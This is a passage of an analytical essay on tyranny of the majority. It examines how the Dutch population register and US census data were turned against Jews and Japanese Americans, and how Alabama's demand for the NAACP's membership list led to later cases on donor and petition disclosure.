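But the minority Calhoun wanted to protect was itself holding down a far larger group. He treated slavery as an interest that deserved a veto, and the slaves as part of what that interest owned, although they were most of the population of his own state, South Carolina. A rule that every affected group must consent protects only the groups that are already recognised. Slaves with a veto could have blocked any law for keeping them in slavery, but Calhoun's scheme gave the veto to their owners, who could have used it to block any law to free them.

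Lincoln's requirement of consent, like Calhoun's veto, lets one party refuse what a majority wants, but the two protect different things. A slave who refuses to be governed by a master claims authority over his own life, while a slaveholder who vetoes abolition claims authority over someone else's. Calhoun could not accept that a slave had authority over his own life, and Lincoln told the crowd at Alton that Calhoun and his school had denied the truth of the Declaration of Independence.

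The Supreme Court, the sort of body in which Tocqueville had placed some of his hopes, also protected the slaveholders. In Dred Scott (1857), it held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories and that Black people could not be citizens. The Court overrode an elected legislature to protect the rights of a slaveholding minority.

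## Population records in wartime: Dutch Jews and Japanese Americans

Tocqueville's American majority had no office that knew who lived in each house, and he thought this lack of information helped keep rulers from managing people individually. Some democracies had such information by 1940. The Dutch state kept a current card on every resident, and the United States Census Bureau could work out how many people of Japanese ancestry lived on a given city block. Within three years officials had used both sets of records against a minority. Only the American case is a tyranny of the majority, because officials there acted for an elected government with most of the public behind it, while those in the Netherlands acted for a foreign occupier.

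### A card for every resident

Dutch municipalities had recorded their inhabitants unevenly since the early nineteenth century. Stadsarchief Delft's *Bevolkingsadministratie* (2019) explains that from 1 January 1850 the law required each one to keep a population register. Residents had to report moves and marriages, and clerks updated the register each time, whereas a census counts people on one day about every ten years. Clerks first wrote in bound volumes, then on loose family cards, and from 1938 on a separate card for each person. When someone moved, the old municipality forwarded the card to the new one, which is why Dutch Genealogy's *Personal record card* likens it to an "administrative twin".

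Methorst and Lentz, the two officials in charge of the system, were proud of it. *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (1936), their article in a German statistical journal, called the register a collection of "paper people" who stood in for the real ones, so that the authorities could find out whatever they wanted to know. Methorst and Lentz had research and ordinary administration in mind, and they noted that Belgium had kept such a register since 1847, Italy since 1871 and Denmark since 1924.

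The Dutch cards also recorded religion. This was unremarkable in a country where Catholics and Protestants had their own political parties and the census counted people by denomination. A Jewish resident's card showed whether he belonged to the Portuguese or the Dutch Israelite congregation. The religion entry was not designed to single out Jews, since everyone's card had one.

### The decree of January 1941

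Germany invaded in May 1940, and the occupiers soon wanted a list of all Jews by name. They first planned to have officials compile it from the municipal registers without asking Jews for anything. Jacob Lentz, co-author of the 1936 article and by then head of the inspectorate that supervised the registers, advised against this. The historian Peter Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, reports two objections, drawing on Lentz's own recollections in the file of the post-war inquiry into his conduct. The cards showed only membership of a congregation, whereas the Nazi definition of a Jew depended on grandparents, and tracing everyone's ancestry through older records would take years. Lentz also expected the German security police to make a mess of such a list.

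So the occupiers made people register themselves, and Lentz drafted the instructions. On 10 January 1941, Hitler's governor, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, decreed that everyone with even one Jewish grandparent had to register (Reichskommissar, 1941). He counted a grandparent as Jewish automatically if they had ever belonged to a Jewish congregation, so a supposedly racial definition rested on religious membership.

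Almost everyone registered. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) gives a total of 160,820 people, of whom the Germans classed 140,001 as Jews and the rest as partly Jewish. Tammes, drawing on the historian Loe de Jong, says that many people assumed the authorities could easily find the same facts in government files or the congregations' own records, and that neighbours and colleagues knew anyway. The old register therefore helped the occupiers, even though they had not compiled their list from it, because it made withholding the information seem pointless.

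Mayors also had to check each registration form against the person's card in the population records. In March 1942 Lentz, on German orders, asked mayors to search all their cards for Jews who had failed to register, looking for members of a Jewish congregation, Jewish-sounding names and relatives of known Jews. Tammes could not establish how many mayors carried out this laborious task, though Alkmaar sent in one extra form.

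Clerks marked the cards of registered Jews with a "J" and fixed a small clip to the top to make the cards quick to find. Jews needed a permit to move house, and municipalities told the police about anyone who moved without one. In mid-1942 most provinces told their mayors to send alphabetical lists of Jewish residents, with exact addresses, to the German office that organised the deportations. These lists updated the 1941 forms, and most Jews either received a summons at the address on file or were at that address when the police came.

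Even the totals did harm. In 1941, 18,886 of the people whom the Germans classed as fully Jewish appeared to have a non-Jewish husband or wife. Such marriages later became a ground for exemption from deportation. The inspectorate found the number implausible, and in September 1942 the Germans made these couples declare their marriages again. By the end of November only about 9,500 people had done so. Some of the original answers were mistakes, but Tammes thinks that without the statistics the discrepancy might have gone unnoticed, and thousands more people might have qualified for exemption.

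### The identity card and the attacks on the registries

Before the war, Dutch people could choose whether to apply for identity papers. Under the occupation, everyone aged fifteen or over had to have an identity card, which Lentz designed. It used watermarked paper and special ink, and had a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number. Carrying it became compulsory on 1 January 1942, according to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*. Jews' cards had a large "J" on them.

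Forgers could still alter the cards. The National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* describes Alice Cohn, a German Jewish graphic artist who had fled to the Netherlands in 1936. She filled in blank cards, swapped photographs and changed details, and saved hundreds of people. But Lentz had also set up a central registry of the cards, so an official who doubted one could look up the original and might detect a forgery that had fooled a policeman in the street.

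The resistance therefore attacked the records. On 27 March 1943 a group that included the artists Willem Arondeus and Gerrit van der Veen entered the Amsterdam population registry disguised as policemen and blew up part of it. Most of the cards survived, and the Germans shot twelve of those involved that July. In April 1944 the Royal Air Force bombed the inspectorate's building in The Hague and destroyed most of the original registration forms. Both attacks could help people still in hiding, but the deportations had begun in July 1942, and the last big round-ups in Amsterdam took place in September 1943.

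In April 1946 the Dutch authorities told municipalities to send in the cards marked "J" for destruction. But many towns had kept copies of the lists they made for the German police, and Croes and Tammes later used these copies to work out who had survived.

### How much the register explains

Griffioen and Zeller report in *The Netherlands*, a comparison written for the Anne Frank House, that about 104,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, or 74 per cent, did not survive. They put the share at about 38 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Several historians have blamed the quality of Dutch records for much of the gap. J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes summarises, gave most weight to an efficient bureaucracy with nearly complete registration and identity cards that were hard to forge. Others went further and called registration a necessary step towards deportation.

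Tammes tested these claims by comparing 21 countries and areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. He sorted them by whether the authorities had registered Jews beforehand, only late or in part, or not at all. If registration had been necessary, few Jews should have died where there was none. That was true of Denmark, but in the other three unregistered areas between 90 and 100 per cent died. Where Jews had been registered beforehand, the share who died ranged from 18 per cent in Bulgaria to 92 per cent in Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian rule. Overall, death rates were somewhat higher where there was less registration, though the difference was not statistically significant.

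This disproves the claim that registration was necessary. It is weaker evidence that registration made no difference in the Netherlands, because the killing in the east worked differently. In Lithuania or Ukraine, killing squads shot people near their homes, and local helpers pointed out who was Jewish. In Amsterdam the police were looking for people who had lived among other Dutch citizens for generations, so an address was far more useful. Twenty-odd cases are also too few to detect a moderate effect when the cases differ in so many other ways.

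Croes compares survival rates within the Netherlands. Every municipality registered Jews in the same way, yet the proportion who survived varied widely. It was 25 per cent in Amsterdam, 52 per cent in Enschede, 12 per cent in Winschoten, 59 per cent in Aalten and 19 per cent in neighbouring Winterswijk. The province of Zeeland, where officials began listing Jews as early as June 1940, had the highest survival rate. Croes concludes that registration could at most make persecution easier, and that it cannot explain the low national survival rate.

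The first half of that conclusion follows from his data, but the second does not. A factor that is the same everywhere cannot explain why survival differed between towns, but it can still lower survival in all of them. If the register had led to ten more deaths per hundred Jews in every town, the differences between towns would be the same. Only a comparison with places that lacked such records could detect this effect, and Belgium and France are poor comparisons because both registered Jews too. Griffioen and Zeller note in a longer comparison, EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, that French police worked from names and addresses in French files when they arrested almost 13,000 people in and around Paris in July 1942.

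Griffioen and Zeller explain the gap mainly by what happened after registration. In the Netherlands the German police controlled the deportations almost alone and used deception more than open violence. They granted temporary exemptions, which reached 46,000 in December 1942, and then gradually withdrew them. In Belgium, brutal round-ups in August and September 1942 drove most of the remaining Jews into hiding at once. In France the Vichy government first helped with mass arrests, then stopped them after protests from the churches. Networks that hid people also formed later in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. Dutch regular police made about 24 per cent of the arrests, and Griffioen and Zeller attribute almost a third of the gap with Belgium to the larger part that local police played in the Netherlands.

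Croes places more weight on the search for people in hiding. He estimates that at least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands and that the police and paid informers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium, where a similar number hid, at most 8,240 were caught. Griffioen and Zeller think his figure for arrests is too high, because some of the 12,000 had broken other rules, such as the curfew. They estimate that about a third of those in hiding were caught. Croes also found that fewer Jews survived in towns with more pro-German policemen.

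These explanations are compatible with the register having played a role. A list of addresses is only useful against people who are still at home, and the exemptions gave Jews a reason to stay there. Tammes himself attributes the high Dutch toll partly to registration, and he describes the Amsterdam police using the addresses to fetch thousands of people from their homes in the evenings. The Germans had lists in Belgium as well, but the violence there drove Jews from the listed addresses. Dutch records probably made the deportations faster and more complete, but how useful they were depended on the Germans' tactics and the help the Germans received. Nobody has measured the register's separate effect, so the popular claim that it explains the Dutch death rate goes beyond the evidence.

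### An occupier and Dutch officials

Dutch voters had not asked for any of this. The country had been a parliamentary democracy for decades, and its law had not distinguished between Jewish and other citizens for almost 150 years. The Dutch Nazi party lost half its votes between 1935 and 1937, as it became openly antisemitic. In February 1941, after German police had seized about 400 Jewish men in Amsterdam, workers there and in nearby towns held a general strike, which the Germans put down by force. Writers on privacy often cite the Dutch register as a warning, with good reason, but it is not evidence of what a democratic majority will do.

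It does fit Tocqueville's other fear, that a new ruler would find an administration ready for use. The Dutch cabinet had fled to London and left its senior civil servants with instructions to stay and cooperate. The Germans could therefore govern about nine million people with a supervisory staff that the history-education site Lernen aus der Geschichte puts at about 2,000. Tocqueville had counted on local bodies to obstruct such power, and the Dutch registers were in local hands. But by early May 1941 all but twelve of the 1,050 municipalities had reported on their Jewish residents, and Tammes found none that sabotaged or disrupted the work. Local control made little difference when every town kept the same kind of card under the same rules. When the inspectorate queried 324 municipalities about incomplete or incorrect forms, the mayors promptly supplied what was missing.

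Repurposing is the use of data collected for one purpose for another, often against the people it describes. A Dutch Jew who told a clerk his religion in 1938 had no reason to distrust the government. He could not trust the government of 1941 in the same way, but it inherited his record. People who judge a database by its present owner's intentions overlook the risk that a later owner will misuse it, and no election result removes that risk.

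Population registers serve many ordinary needs, and this history is not a reason to abolish them. Belgium and Denmark also had registers, and most Jews in both countries survived. In Denmark the Germans raided the offices of the Jewish community to find names and addresses, which suggests that they could not get them from the state. The community had already moved its current papers to the national archive, and more than 90 per cent of Danish Jews escaped. But an entry such as religion, which can identify members of a vulnerable group, needs a much stronger justification than an address does, because a later ruler can use it to pick people out.

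### Removal with the public's approval

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which allowed the army to exclude "any persons" from areas it designated. The order did not mention Japanese Americans, but a later official commission, whose report the National Archives publishes, found that the president, the responsible cabinet officers and the West Coast's members of Congress all knew how the army would use it. Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's exclusion orders. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, and the government held them in guarded camps.

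The first plans had covered German and Italian nationals as well. According to the army history reproduced by Digital History, there were about 58,000 Italian and 22,000 German aliens in the Pacific states. The army never ordered a mass removal of either group, but it did remove American citizens whose parents or grandparents had come from Japan.

Most Americans approved of the removals. In a national poll of March and April 1942, which YouGov (2025) revisits, 93 per cent said it was right to move Japanese non-citizens away from the Pacific coast, and 1 per cent said it was wrong. Fewer, 59 per cent, favoured moving citizens of Japanese ancestry, and 25 per cent were against it. The War Relocation Authority, which ran the camps, sent early results to John J. McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, and asked him to keep them confidential. The Office of Facts and Figures' *Preliminary Results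 of Nation-wide Survey of Public Opinion on Japanese Evacuation* (1942) reports that 64 per cent wanted the people who were moved kept under strict guard as prisoners of war, while 29 per cent would have let them move about fairly freely. Two thirds thought the government alone should decide what work these people did.

The poll was taken after Roosevelt signed the order, so it cannot show that public opinion caused the order. Some people may have approved because their president had already acted. The public was also more hesitant about citizens than the army was, since the army made no exception for them. But an elected president and Congress had adopted the policy, and most people supported even its harshest part, so it still counts as a majority's use of its power.

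Japanese Americans on the Pacific coast had almost no power at the polls. Of the 112,353 people of Japanese ancestry in the Pacific states in 1940, 40,869 were immigrants who could not vote because the law barred them from becoming citizens. The other 71,484 were citizens by birth, though many were still too young to vote. People of Japanese ancestry made up about one in a thousand people in the United States, and they had little hope of finding allies while the war lasted. Gallup reports that in December 1942 Americans opposed letting them return to the coast after the war by 48 per cent to 35.

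### What the Census Bureau handed over

The army needed to know where Japanese Americans lived. The 1940 census had asked about race, and during the war the Census Bureau compiled tables for areas as small as city blocks. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that in 2000 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer established that the bureau had released such data for neighbourhoods in California, Arizona, Wyoming, Colorado, Utah, Idaho and Arkansas. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the bureau from 1998 to 2001, explained in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the tables identified no individual but showed on which blocks officials were most likely to find Japanese Americans.

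A rule against identifying individuals did not protect Japanese Americans, because the government was targeting everyone of Japanese ancestry in a region and could plan with counts by block. Confidentiality works well for a person who fears that a neighbour or the tax office will read his answers, but it does little for people who are in danger because they belong to a group.

As with the Dutch register, the Census Bureau's tables probably made the removal of Japanese Americans quicker and more thorough. Snopes, in its account of the research, says that they helped "facilitate and accelerate" the removal. The bureau did not create the group or the wish to remove it, and the army could have found these communities without the tables because they were already visible and concentrated.

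The census law of 1929 had promised respondents confidentiality. Anderson and Seltzer explain that Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in March 1942, set that promise aside and let the Secretary of Commerce release individual records, including names, for use in the war. By their account, reported in the Los Angeles Times (2007), the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the law.

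In August 1943 the Secret Service asked the Census Bureau for a list of all Japanese Americans in the Washington area. According to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*, a man had been overheard on a train carrying interned Japanese Americans, urging people to kill Roosevelt. He was hospitalized for schizophrenia that year. The bureau supplied the list, which The Honolulu Advertiser says included names, addresses, ages, sex, citizenship and occupations. One man's threat thus led the government to collect personal details about everyone in the area who shared his ancestry. Anderson said it was unclear whether the Secret Service had watched any of them.

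For decades the Census Bureau denied releasing such information. History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data* reports that it apologised in 2000, but only for the tables. The bureau had no file on the Washington request. Seltzer and Anderson found the evidence in 2007 by searching the records of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled requests from other agencies, and they found the list in Roosevelt's presidential library. They concluded that the release had broken no law.

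That conclusion makes the case more troubling. Tocqueville held that tyranny can be lawful, and the 1943 disclosure is a clear example, since Congress had authorised it by ordinary statute. People who answered the 1940 census had relied on a confidentiality rule from 1929, but Congress cancelled it two years after the census, when they could no longer take back their answers. The wartime power lapsed in 1947, and Anderson writes that in 1976 Congress removed most of the remaining language that allowed the release of individual records. A later Congress could restore it, and since 2025 the federal government has been pooling other records for immigration enforcement.

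Tables that don't name individuals have remained available. According to Fordham University's account of Seltzer's work, it emerged in 2004 that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures from the 2000 census on people of Arab ancestry, broken down by ZIP code.

### Korematsu and the apology

Tocqueville expected judges to slow a majority down, though not to stop it. A court convicted Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, of disobeying the army's order to leave his home area. He appealed, arguing that the order violated the Constitution, and on 18 December 1944 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that any law restricting a single racial group was immediately suspect and needed the strictest scrutiny, but he accepted the army's claim that it had no time to separate loyal from disloyal people.

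The dissenters pointed out that the claim had little support. Justice Frank Murphy called the exclusion racism and noted that the authorities could have held individual hearings, as they had for people of German and Italian origin. Justice Robert Jackson thought that judges could hardly assess a general's reasons in wartime, but that they should not write those reasons into constitutional law. He argued that an army order lasts no longer than the emergency, while a court ruling that approves it sets a principle any later government can use. Keeping the Dutch cards created a similar danger, since they too remained available for later use.

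On the same day as Korematsu, the Court ruled unanimously in Ex parte Endo that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. This gave some protection, but only after most of the prisoners had spent more than two years in camps, and the Court did not overturn the removal itself. Korematsu is the hardest case for anyone who relies on courts to protect minorities. The justices had the right rule, but it failed because they believed the executive about the facts. Between 2013 and 2018, India's Supreme Court would reopen the question of whether courts can protect minorities in its rulings on privacy and gay rights.

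The army's account of the danger from Japanese Americans was wrong, and the government had reason to know it. In 1983 a federal judge in San Francisco vacated Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld reports contradicting that account. The Supreme Court's ruling against him still stood. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the ruling was "gravely wrong the day it was decided", in a decision upholding President Trump's ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Court was repeating the mistake of accepting a weak security claim against an unpopular group.

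Congress acted before the Court did. In 1988 it passed a law, signed by President Ronald Reagan, that apologised and granted $20,000 to each surviving detainee. An elected majority thus repaired part of the harm an earlier one had done, but only after 46 years, when many of the victims had died.

Public opinion has also reversed. YouGov asked similar questions in 2025 and found that 17 per cent of Americans thought it had been right to move and imprison citizens of Japanese ancestry, while 53 per cent thought it had not. The policy was wrong regardless of what the majority thought in 1942 or 2025, because the government punished people for their ancestry, without hearings, on a claim of danger that its own reports contradicted.

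Regret over the treatment of one group has not reliably led people to oppose similar treatment of another. In a Newsweek poll shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 30 per cent favoured putting Arabs and Arab Americans under special surveillance and 62 per cent called it a mistake. The question mentioned the treatment of Japanese Americans. When YouGov asked about the same idea in 2025, 34 per cent supported it and only 40 per cent called it a mistake.

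## Alabama, 1956 to 1958: the state's demand for the NAACP's membership list

The Dutch and American governments already held the records that officials turned against a minority, but in Alabama in 1956 the state wanted a list held by a private organisation. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded in 1909 and incorporated in New York, led the fight against racial segregation in the American courts. Its lawyers had won Brown v. Board of Education in 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Alabama's elected attorney general, John Patterson, asked a state court to make the NAACP hand over the names and addresses of all its Alabama members.

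### A suit about registration

Patterson sued the NAACP on 1 June 1956 on the narrow legal ground that it had not registered with the state, as Alabama required of companies from other states before they did business there. The NAACP had had branches in Alabama since 1918 but thought the law did not cover a non-commercial body. Most of Patterson's complaint concerned other things. The court file, LDF's *NAACP v. Alabama Transcript of Record* (1957), records that he accused the NAACP of paying two Black women, Autherine Lucy and Polly Myers Hudson, to test the University of Alabama's refusal to admit Black students, and of financing the boycott of Montgomery's segregated buses. He thought the publicity had damaged the state's reputation, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *NAACP v. Alabama*.

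Judge Walter B. Jones issued an order the same day without hearing from the NAACP. It barred the organisation from recruiting, collecting dues or keeping an office in Alabama. It also barred the NAACP from filing registration papers, a ban Patterson had not requested. The NAACP was therefore on trial for failing to register while the order forbade it to register. It filled in the forms anyway and offered to file them if Jones lifted the ban.

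In July Patterson said he needed the NAACP's records to prepare for trial. He asked for lists of members and donors, a year's correspondence with anyone in Alabama, and any letters to or from Claudette Colvin and the other women who had sued to desegregate Montgomery's buses. Jones ordered the NAACP to produce much of this, including the membership list but not the list of donors. When it refused, he held it in contempt and fined it $10,000, rising to $100,000 if it did not produce the records within five days. The NAACP then handed over nearly everything except the names of its ordinary members, and on 31 July Jones imposed the full $100,000.

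The Civil Rights Movement Archive's *Civil Rights Movement History 1956*, an account sympathetic to the movement, puts the fine at more than $1.1 million in 2024 dollars. The NAACP's property in Alabama was office furniture and supplies worth about $400. Under Alabama law, a party in contempt could not get a hearing on the original dispute, so the temporary ban stayed in force without a trial.

Patterson said he wanted the names to find out whether the NAACP was doing business in the state, and testified that he would not need the records if it admitted this. Knowles-Gardner (2024), in *The First Amendment to the Constitution, Associational Freedom, and the Future*, argues from archival research that the real aim was to put the NAACP out of business in Alabama, which the suit did for eight years. She works for the Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns against disclosure rules, but the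 order of 1 June supports her argument because it barred the NAACP from registering, which the state would have allowed if registration were all it wanted.

Alabama's officials had their voters behind them, and Patterson won the governorship in 1958. About a third of Alabamians were Black, and the state kept most of them from voting, so a majority was using its power against a largely excluded group. In some places the voters were themselves a minority. Black people made up 80 per cent of Wilcox County's population, and none of them could vote. The legislature passed a law for that county alone, requiring membership organisations to report their members' names and pay a fee for each one. Its exemptions left only civil rights groups and unions covered. Governor Jim Folsom vetoed the law as undemocratic, and the legislature overrode him.

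### What happened to people whose names came out

In Selma, several NAACP members signed a petition asking the school board to consider desegregation. Someone published their names, and their employers dismissed them. The NAACP gave the court the members' sworn statements, along with evidence that new laws for Macon and Marengo counties let school boards dismiss teachers who belonged to organisations favouring integration.

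Louisiana is the clearest example of what a state could do with a membership list. In 1924 it had passed a law against the Ku Klux Klan that required organisations to file their members' names. According to the Civil Rights Movement Archive, nobody enforced the law until 1956, when the state used it against the NAACP. A few branches complied, and the White Citizens Councils, segregationist groups backed by landowners, merchants and employers, immediately organised economic reprisals against those branches' members. The NAACP's Louisiana membership fell from 13,000 in 65 branches to 1,700 in seven. Louisiana also banned the organisation from operating, so disclosure alone cannot explain the fall.

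Teachers were especially exposed because they worked for the state. South Carolina barred city and state employees from belonging to the NAACP. Septima Clark, a Charleston teacher who had declared her membership, wrote to 726 Black colleagues urging them to protest. Only 26 replied, and four went with her to see the superintendent. Clark lost her job. She believed that the state would have backed down if every teacher had declared membership, because it could not have closed all the schools. She may well have been right, but each teacher had to decide without knowing what the others would do, and the first few to come forward would have been easy to replace.

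Mississippi collected names through its own agency, the Sovereignty Commission, which it set up in 1956 to defend segregation. The commission paid Black informers to report on their neighbours. By 1959 it had indexed more than 4,000 supposed "race agitators", and it singled out activists for dismissal, eviction and prosecution on false charges.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NAACP on 30 June 1958. Alabama argued that the NAACP had used the wrong form of appeal in the state courts, but Justice John Marshall Harlan found that the Alabama courts' earlier decisions had allowed it. He also held that the NAACP could assert its members' rights, because a member who came to court to defend his anonymity would lose it by appearing.

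Harlan next held that people have a constitutional liberty to join together to advance their beliefs, and that a state can restrain this liberty without banning anything. He compared forced disclosure of membership to a law making members of a religion or party wear identifying armbands, which would leave everyone free to belong but make fewer people willing to. He concluded that privacy may often be indispensable to freedom of association, particularly for groups with dissident beliefs.

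Harlan also required evidence that this general claim held in Alabama. The NAACP had shown, and the state had not disputed, that members whose names became known had faced dismissal, economic reprisals and threats of violence. Harlan thought exposure would probably make some members leave and discourage others from joining.

Alabama replied that any such harm would come from private citizens, for whose conduct the state was not responsible. This was its best argument, because the Fourteenth Amendment, on which the NAACP relied, restrains states, not employers or neighbours. Harlan answered that what mattered was "the interplay of governmental and private action", because private pressure could begin only after the state had used its power to extract the names. In the *NAACP v. Alabama Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (1956), Carter, Marshall and colleagues had argued that elected officials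 and private individuals were both determined to punish anyone who sought desegregation. Harlan needed to find only that the state's demand would foreseeably lead to reprisals, not that the two groups had conspired.

A restraint of this kind can still be lawful if the state has a strong enough reason for it. Alabama said it needed the list to decide whether the NAACP had to register. Harlan noted that the NAACP had already admitted operating in Alabama, offered to register, and supplied its officers' names and the number of its members. The names of ordinary members would add almost nothing on that question. The Court therefore set aside the contempt judgment and the fine. Hugo Black, who had written the 1944 Korematsu opinion, joined Harlan's. In Korematsu the justices had accepted the army's account of why it could not hold hearings, but they tested Alabama's explanation and found that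 it did not justify the demand.

Harlan also had to deal with a 1928 precedent upholding a New York law that required the Klan to file its membership list. He distinguished the case because the Klan had a record of violence and intimidation and had refused to give New York any information at all.

### Secrecy as a protection

The Black Pennsylvanians whom Tocqueville described had the right to vote but were too frightened to use it. NAACP members in Alabama were in a similar position, since no state law made it a crime for a private citizen to believe in integration. The 1958 ruling did not protect members from an employer who learned of their membership, but it made their membership harder to discover. It is therefore a legal answer to social tyranny that works without changing anyone's opinion or policing private conduct.

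Letting a group withhold its membership list protects only beliefs and memberships, and only while people keep quiet about them. It would not have helped the Pennsylvanians, because their neighbours could see their skin colour and who came to the polls. The signers in Selma had to give their names because a petition needs them. The NAACP's officers gave up their names too, and some members had to be public for the movement to achieve anything. The evidence Harlan relied on also came from people whom exposure had already ruined. If a court requires such evidence, a group cannot win until some of its members have suffered.

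The ruling did not let the NAACP back into Alabama. FIRE's *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Alabama* says the state's supreme court "again affirmed" the fine, holding that the U.S. Supreme Court had been mistaken about how far the NAACP had complied. The organisation could not operate there again until the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled three more times, in 1959, 1961 and 1964. The Court eventually stopped Alabama, although Tocqueville had written that judges could only slow the people, but state officials kept the NAACP out for the eight years in which the civil rights movement was growing fastest. Activists had to organise under other names, as the Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth did in Birmingham with the Alabama Christian Movement for Human Rights.

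### Petition signers and charity donors

Later groups that claimed the same protection had much less in common with Black Alabamians. In 2009 Washington State extended nearly all the rights of marriage to registered domestic partners, including same-sex couples. Opponents collected more than 137,000 signatures to force a referendum. Supporters of the law requested the petitions under the state's public records act, intending to post the names online. Signers sued to block the release, saying they would face harassment.

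In Doe v. Reed (2010), the Supreme Court ruled against the signers by eight votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that publishing petitions helps the public catch fraud and errors that officials miss. But he said the signers of a particular petition could win an exemption by showing a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. A federal judge later found the evidence in this case too weak, and the state released the names. Justice Antonin Scalia went further, arguing that democracy depends on citizens with the courage to take political positions in public.

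Doe v. Reed is consistent with the 1958 ruling. The names in Washington served the state's stated purpose for releasing them, unlike the names Alabama demanded. Signing the Washington petition was also an exercise of public power, since enough signatures would suspend a law and put other people's rights to a vote. The Selma petition could only ask a school board to consider something, and its signers could easily have met the test that the Washington signers failed.

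Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021) departed further from Harlan's reasoning. California required charities that raised money there to give its attorney general the names of their largest donors, usually those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. The state promised confidentiality but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the lists online. The lead challenger belonged to the political network of the billionaire brothers Charles and David Koch, and it produced evidence of threats against its supporters. The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for every charity, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. Roberts found that California rarely used the lists to begin fraud investigations and could request them when it suspected a particular charity.

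Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Bonta, objected that earlier challengers had needed to show that disclosure was likely to bring reprisals on them. She added that the rule did not burden the many donors who like to see their names on buildings. She was right about the precedents. Harlan had rested his decision on the NAACP's evidence of reprisals, and in 1982 the Court exempted the tiny Socialist Workers Party from campaign disclosure laws because it could document years of harassment. Instead of requiring such evidence, the majority in Bonta looked more closely at whether the state needed the information at all.

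### The First Choice subpoena

The most recent case involves First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a faith-based nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women against abortion. The state began investigating whether its websites misled donors and clients, and in November 2023 the attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed records that included donors' names, home addresses and places of employment. According to Oyez's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin*, a state court declined to quash the subpoena but did not order First Choice to hand over the records immediately, and told the two sides to negotiate. Federal courts dismissed First Choice's own suit as premature because no judge had yet compelled it to produce anything.

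On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donors' names injures the organisation as soon as an official makes it, because it may frighten off donors while it is outstanding, and that promises of confidentiality do not remove the injury. First Choice could therefore sue in federal court. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the Court did not rule on whether the subpoena itself violated the First Amendment, so New Jersey may still obtain some of the names.

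The timing still matters. The NAACP could reach the Supreme Court only after two contempt judgments and two defeats in Alabama's highest court. A group in its position today could argue that it was injured the day the demand arrived, though other doctrines can still keep federal judges out of a dispute that a state court is already hearing.

### Who should have the shield

People who favour transparency argue that these later claimants use a protection meant for a persecuted minority without being in the same situation. A tenant farmer in Alabama could lose his job, home and credit at once, perhaps at the word of one man. A donor who gives thousands of dollars to a political charity seldom depends on anyone in that way, and his money helps to shape the laws that others live under. Voters have reason to want to know who is paying, and a state needs records to catch a fraudulent charity. Mother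 Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) makes the point about investigations in its title, which criticises the First Choice ruling. Anonymity can also shelter people who want to harm a weaker group, as hoods did for the Klan, and Calhoun had demanded protection for a minority in order to keep other people enslaved.

Defenders of a neutral rule reply that officials cannot be trusted to decide which causes deserve privacy. Patterson's complaint against the NAACP alleged injury to the "civil rights" of Alabama's citizens, and Louisiana used a law written for the Klan against the NAACP. If the NAACP's privacy had depended on whether officials approved of its purposes, it would have lost in every southern state. The American Civil Liberties Union supports abortion rights, but WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center*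 reports that it backed First Choice. Annunciation House, a Catholic charity that shelters migrants in Texas, also backed First Choice after the Texas attorney general demanded its own records. In Bonta, the NAACP's former legal arm joined a brief on the donors' side.

Gorsuch wrote, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026), that associational rights have special significance for "political, social, religious, and other minorities". Almost anyone can be in such a minority. Opponents of abortion are outnumbered in New Jersey but control the governments of many other states. The NAACP was in a similar position in 1956, when it was harassed in Alabama but had the federal courts on its side. The danger to a group depends on who holds power where the demand is made, so a list of protected groups would be a poor guide to who needs secrecy.

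A rule that is neutral between causes is better, but it need not give every donor the same protection. Harlan asked whether exposure was likely to bring reprisals and whether the state needed the names for the purpose it gave. Courts can apply both tests without judging anyone's beliefs, and the tests distinguish a dues-paying member in Selma from a donor who would lose nothing by being named. Courts could make the first test less harsh by accepting evidence of credible threats, or of reprisals against similar groups, so that people don't have to suffer reprisals before they are protected. Bonta largely dropped the first test, and so gave wealthy donors protection against a danger that many of them do not face.

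Southern officials demanded the NAACP's membership lists in the name of general laws, but the Civil Rights Movement Archive points out that they never required the White Citizens Councils or the Klan to surrender theirs.

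## India, 2013 to 2018: privacy and the rights of gay people

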